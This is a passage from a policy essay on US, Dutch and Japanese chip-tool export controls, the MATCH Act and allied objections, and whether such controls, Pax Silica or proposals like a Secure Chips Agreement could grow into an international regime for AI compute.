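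The Dutch object mainly to the bill's reach. The Dutch government told parliament that each country is responsible for its own export controls, and that it had raised its objections with members of Congress and the American administration. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, argued the Dutch case in Washington in June. The Standard's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill* described the bill as containing mechanisms to "coerce allied countries". During the same visit, Sjoerdsma signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*. The Dutch were evidently willing to cooperate with Washington as long as they kept control of their own licensing decisions.

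Dutch opposition to the MATCH Act hardened as the bill advanced. By November the government was calling the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times relayed a Reuters report that Sjoerdsma planned to ask Washington not to enforce the bill if it became law, and would consider countermeasures with the EU (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress, The Hague Insider reported on 5 December (*Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

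At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cited Politico. He added that European controls were effective and had no leakage. This does not fully answer the bill's sponsors, who object largely to sales and servicing that European law allows. His offer to deepen coordination through dialogue on an equal footing was a stronger point, since the bill offers talks with a deadline and a penalty for only one side.

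Japan's position is less clear. The MATCH Act would cover Tokyo Electron as well as ASML, but the protests of late November and early December came from European governments. The Dutch government told parliament that it was in contact with other countries about the bill, but would not say what they had discussed. Japan may share the Dutch objections but prefer to raise them privately, or it may expect to satisfy the Americans with further controls of its own.

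China provided 33 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expects about 20 per cent in 2026. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. A ban on immersion scanners would reduce new sales, while the servicing rules would affect income from machines ASML has already sold. The measures would also hurt suppliers such as the German optics maker Zeiss, which warned of a disproportionate burden on European high-tech companies.

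China could also penalise firms for complying. In April 2026 it adopted regulations against foreign laws that reach beyond their own territory. A toolmaker that stops servicing a Chinese factory because of an American order could face penalties in China, and one that continues could face them in the United States. This conflict is worse for a Dutch or Japanese firm when the order is American than when its own government has decided to block the sale. Allied governments could use this to argue for keeping the controls national. In July Beijing also denounced the plan to put chip controls in the defence bill, calling the controls a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

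### Whether pressure rules out a regime

Even if the MATCH Act passes and the allies give way, the result could still be a regime. In the same collection as Krasner's definition, the political scientist Oran Young distinguished three origins of regimes. Some arise spontaneously, some are negotiated, and others are "imposed orders", in which a dominant power gets weaker states to conform through coercion, inducements or both. This last category includes both open compulsion and quieter ways of shaping what others find worthwhile. The December 2024 exemption is closer to the quieter kind, and the MATCH Act is closer to open compulsion.

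CoCom, too, began under pressure. Under the US Battle Act of 1951, a country that knowingly shipped restricted goods to the Soviet bloc could lose American military, economic and financial aid. For goods other than arms and the most sensitive materials, the president could make an exception if cutting off aid would harm American security, and presidents repeatedly did so. The Europeans had a real say in the committee despite the threat to their aid.

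The Battle Act is an imperfect comparison for the MATCH Act because it threatened to withdraw American aid, whereas the MATCH Act would extend American jurisdiction over goods that other countries make. An ally could escape the Battle Act by giving up aid, which Western Europe gradually came to need less. Its firms would have to do without American parts and technology to escape the MATCH Act.

Pressure can therefore start a regime, but it makes one less durable if nothing else holds the members together. Firms under American jurisdiction have a reason to design American parts out of their machines, even if replacing something like ASML's light sources would take years. Governments under threat have a reason to do only the minimum that Washington will certify and to share less about what their firms sell. CoCom outlasted American aid because its members still found it useful and could vote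 on its decisions. Under the MATCH Act, allied governments would have no vote, and both House versions would expire after five years. An ally that had adopted controls only to avoid American jurisdiction would then lose its main reason to keep them.

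## Whether a group of toolmaking countries can become a regime for AI compute

A compute regime would be a set of standing rules, shared by several states, about who may obtain or use large amounts of AI computing power. The American, Dutch and Japanese controls fall short of that. The three countries have similar rules on chipmaking machines but no common rules on chips or their use, and China and most other countries that own or want large amounts of compute are not part of the arrangement.

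### Tools, chips and use

A Dutch licence requirement can stop a lithography scanner from reaching a chip factory in Shanghai, but it does not affect who buys finished processors from a factory in Taiwan or whether a Chinese company rents them in a data centre abroad. Tool controls also work slowly, by limiting how many advanced chips China can make in later years, whereas controls on chips and cloud services affect who can train a large AI system now. A compute regime would still need the tool controls, because a country that can make its own advanced chips has little reason to accept conditions for importing them.

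The United States alone decides on exports of finished chips. In December 2025 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, defended the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell certain AI chips to China. He said that winning the AI race took both "the best innovation and the most diffusion", according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. American departments jointly review each licence for an advanced chip, including the H200, a powerful data-centre processor from an older generation than Nvidia's best. Allies have no vote in those reviews, nor would they have one if Congress used the defence bill to limit what the administration can approve, as it may do.

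The chip sales put the allies in an awkward position, because Washington was asking them to give up machine sales to China while approving sales of American chips there. The two policies can be reconciled, because imported chips keep Chinese buyers dependent on American suppliers, while imported machines help China replace those suppliers. But an ally that has given up tool sales has no say over when the United States changes its chip policy.

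On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access. Chinese AI developers had been using advanced Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting computing time in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule comes much closer than any tool control to regulating who may use compute, but it too is American. China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

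The United States can negotiate over the use of chips with one country at a time. After meeting with the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, the United States reaffirmed the Emirates' access to American AI chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The Emirati company G42 has built a separate computing environment to meet such conditions. The Netherlands and Japan are not parties to these conditions on the use of compute.

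Even a shared rule on use would be hard to enforce. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three abilities that the American chip controls depend on but do not provide:

- verifying who uses a chip, and for what, after the sale;
- detecting chips that reach a barred buyer through a third country;
- stopping that buyer from getting the same computing power from a cloud service or by combining weaker chips.

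The remote-access rule legally addresses part of the third problem, but officials cannot tell from a licence requirement alone what is running in a foreign data centre.

Ansari rates 20 technical remedies by how ready they are. Cloud companies' billing records already show what hardware a customer uses and for how long, but each company sees only its own customers. Meters built into chips could count the calculations directly, but they still lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that enough of the new chips would come into use only after another four years. After those five and a half to eight years, chip production may no longer be concentrated enough for a few countries to insist on the meters.

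*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a far more ambitious system that could halt dangerous training runs anywhere in the world. Export controls are one of its eleven mechanisms. The others include a global register of chips, identity checks on compute buyers and hardware that caps the number of calculations. A regime with more modest aims could do without the caps, but it would probably need something like the register and the identity checks, and the three toolmaking countries have not publicly agreed on either.

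### What the optimists claim and what they hope for

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the existing controls could develop into a compute regime. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he writes that the chip controls began as a largely unilateral American measure, and that allies then joined because they shared concerns about China and wanted to stay close to Washington. He sees the American controls as the start of "a de facto non-proliferation regime" for the most advanced AI chips (quoted in Ansari).

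Belfield hopes these beginnings will lead to a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would develop in four steps:

1. The supplying countries give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, would be enough to start.
2. They trace who is responsible for each chip and carry out random audits.
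3. They require security features in the chips, such as a way to check their location.
4. They refuse large quantities of chips to any country that does not meet the safety standards of a new international AI agency.

The plan needs only a few active participants. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use items that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Countries outside the agreement would have a reason to comply, because chips go out of date quickly and are hard to stockpile.

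The claim that allies joined the American controls is right about chipmaking tools but overstated for finished chips, which the Dutch and Japanese lists of 2023 did not cover. The hope for Belfield's proposed agreement has also lost some of its basis since 2024. The agreement would extend national regulation of large training runs to other countries, and one of its main models was an American order requiring developers to report such runs, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The EU still places extra obligations on models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, but it does not control the supply of Nvidia chips. Belfield expected the institutions to take years or decades to build, and acknowledged that the case for them would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the need for compute.

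*It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, proposes a narrower arrangement, a "CoCom 2.0" in which the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan would jointly control chipmaking tools, and later the rest of the chip supply chain. Members would apply the same licensing standards, so firms in one country could not take sales that firms in another had lost. The article also argues that if members aligned fully, Washington would not need to apply US law to machines made in allied countries, and China would therefore lose its grounds for punishing firms that comply.

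The proposal depends partly on the STRIDE Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in late April 2026 alongside the MATCH Act. STRIDE would require the State Department to agree on shared objectives with allies and to align controls on tools, materials and design software. Just Security presents it as the incentive that accompanies the MATCH Act's pressure. But the provisions the article describes mainly oblige American officials to coordinate, so the material reward would have to come from elsewhere. The article suggests trade agreements modelled on the American agreement with Taiwan, which offers better access to the US market. In return, Article 5.2 obliges Taiwan to write the American foreign direct product rule into its own regulations.

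Similar bargains might bring the rules closer together faster than years of talks would. They would also resemble Germany's trade bargains of the 1930s, which Ruggie contrasts with multilateralism. Taiwan would adopt a rule that Washington wrote, whereas CoCom's members could veto one another's exceptions. CoCom 2.0 would make the tool controls wider and more consistent without settling who may use the chips.

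### The argument from exclusion

Critics doubt that a coalition against China can grow into a compute regime. They argue that such a regime must eventually bind China and other large holders of compute, and that organising against China makes its agreement less likely and gives it more reason to build its own tools. Threatening or ranking other countries, they say, also erodes the goodwill the regime would need when asking them to join. Different critics make different parts of this argument. Some write for Chinese state media and have an obvious interest in it, but Belfield, who supports the controls, concedes several of the risks.

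Whether the regime needs to include China depends on its purpose. A regime meant to preserve an allied lead would not need China's consent, but one meant to prevent dangerous AI everywhere would fail without China. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI. Chinese developers are also producing models with worrying abilities. In July 2026 British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was better at exploiting software flaws than any earlier model with freely downloadable weights, though well behind the best closed models.

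Belfield argues that suppliers can influence countries outside the agreement by withholding chips. This works on countries that have to import chips, but it works less well on China as China becomes able to make more of its own. Even the case for a suppliers' agreement therefore depends on the tool controls.

Plenty of evidence suggests that China resents the coalition. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the United States and its partners of building "an exclusive small circle". Belfield accepts that China could see a Secure Chips Agreement as antagonistic too, but replies that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access in exchange for verified assurances. Nobody knows whether China would take such an offer. Its hostility to the present controls is weak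 evidence of how it would respond to an arrangement that gave it both duties and rights.

The effect on Chinese toolmaking is harder to judge. The controls gave Chinese factories a strong reason to buy from domestic toolmakers, and Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* attributes to them both a boom in Chinese chip production and a growing smuggling trade. As Just Security explains, Chinese firms also use stockpiled older immersion scanners to print a pattern in several passes, which produces finer features than a single pass can. But Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before October 2022, and the controls strengthened that motive while removing some of the means to achieve it. In 2024 Belfield judged that an independent Chinese supply chain was still years or even decades away. The critics are probably right that exclusion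 speeds up Chinese toolmaking, but that doesn't mean China will have advanced chips sooner than if it could buy the best foreign machines.

The AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, is the best evidence about goodwill. It divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, including the Netherlands and Japan, could get American AI chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely shut out. Most of the world was in between, with national caps on the number of chips. This middle tier included EU members such as Poland and Portugal, and the European Commission objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, partly because, it said, the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

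The worry about depending on Washington remained after the tiers were abolished. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide until July. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep freely downloadable models in reserve. Chinese companies now lead in such models, so American restrictions could push allies towards Chinese technology.

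Resentment has not kept countries away altogether, though. India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were all in the middle tier, and all have since joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. The harm to goodwill seems real but reversible, at least when Washington drops the offending rule and has chips or investment to offer.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group as a precedent

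The optimists' best example of a small club that later admitted China is the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier countries then began meeting privately in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada. The group published common export guidelines in 1978. Many importing countries resented it, and China, which stayed outside, helped Pakistan's nuclear programme. Yet China joined in 2004, and the group now has 48 members.

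China could join the Nuclear Suppliers Group partly because the basic norm came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not from the group itself. The treaty had been in force since 1970, and China joined it in 1992, twelve years before it entered the group. The treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state, so membership did not require it to give up its weapons. China also wanted foreign reactor technology, and American cooperation depended on China's export record. The Soviet Union had helped found the group, so it was not a Western alliance against a rival.

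Little of this applies to compute. No treaty sets a general standard that China could accept before joining the suppliers. More importantly, the Nuclear Suppliers Group asked China to limit what it sold to others, whereas the present chip controls are meant to limit China itself. A closer equivalent would let the United States and China both keep their compute while jointly restricting sales to countries without adequate safeguards. China might see an advantage in that, especially once it exports advanced chips, but other countries might think the two powers were reserving the technology for themselves. Belfield acknowledges the same complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and thinks large chip importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could object.

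Some disputes over nuclear exports continued after the Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China. China supplied more reactors to Pakistan, which other members considered contrary to the group's guidelines. Because the group decides by consensus, China has also been able to keep India out. A compute regime that included China could face the same kind of deadlock that Russia has caused in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

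### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, already has many more members than the three toolmaking countries. Japan and South Korea were among the first seven signatories. Gore-Langton reported that the Netherlands attended the launch but waited to sign until June 2026, when it could act with European partners. Germany and the European Commission, on behalf of the EU, joined the same week. Helberg counted 24 members by then (Tao, 2026, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*). Five of the six proposed members of CoCom 2.0 had joined, and the sixth, Taiwan, had taken part in meetings without signing.

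The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its members to very little. It covers investment, minerals, energy, data centres and "compute and semiconductors", and calls for less dependence on unreliable suppliers, but it does not mention export controls. The closest it comes is recognising the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies", which leaves each country to set its own policies. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies. CEPA, an American think tank, finds the membership criteria unclear and the commitments vague.

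The United States has tried to make membership more demanding. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, relays an August Reuters report on a draft American letter to 35 countries that had signed a related statement on AI. The letter warned them against also joining China's rival AI framework, as Kazakhstan had done, saying that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The same report describes the initiative as pushing members towards coordinated export controls, which the founding text leaves out, so Washington may want the group to adopt them. Such an ultimatum would also make Pax Silica more of a bloc and give critics of exclusion a stronger case.

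A second text, the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, comes closer to controlling technology. Its signatories are Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that it sets out a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies, calls for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect them, and proposes five working groups, one of them on security. If the working groups produced a shared list and met regularly, they would supply two things the 2023 arrangement lacks. For now, the declaration leaves open how governments will carry out their commitments, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) notes. The Netherlands did not sign, so the declaration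 does not unite the three toolmaking countries.

Pax Silica is also moving away from the kind of regime Belfield has in mind, in which countries get chips if they regulate advanced AI. In June nearly three dozen countries signed a Pax Silica statement favouring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Members may well coordinate more closely on supply chains and keeping technology from China, but they have not agreed to limit their own use of compute.
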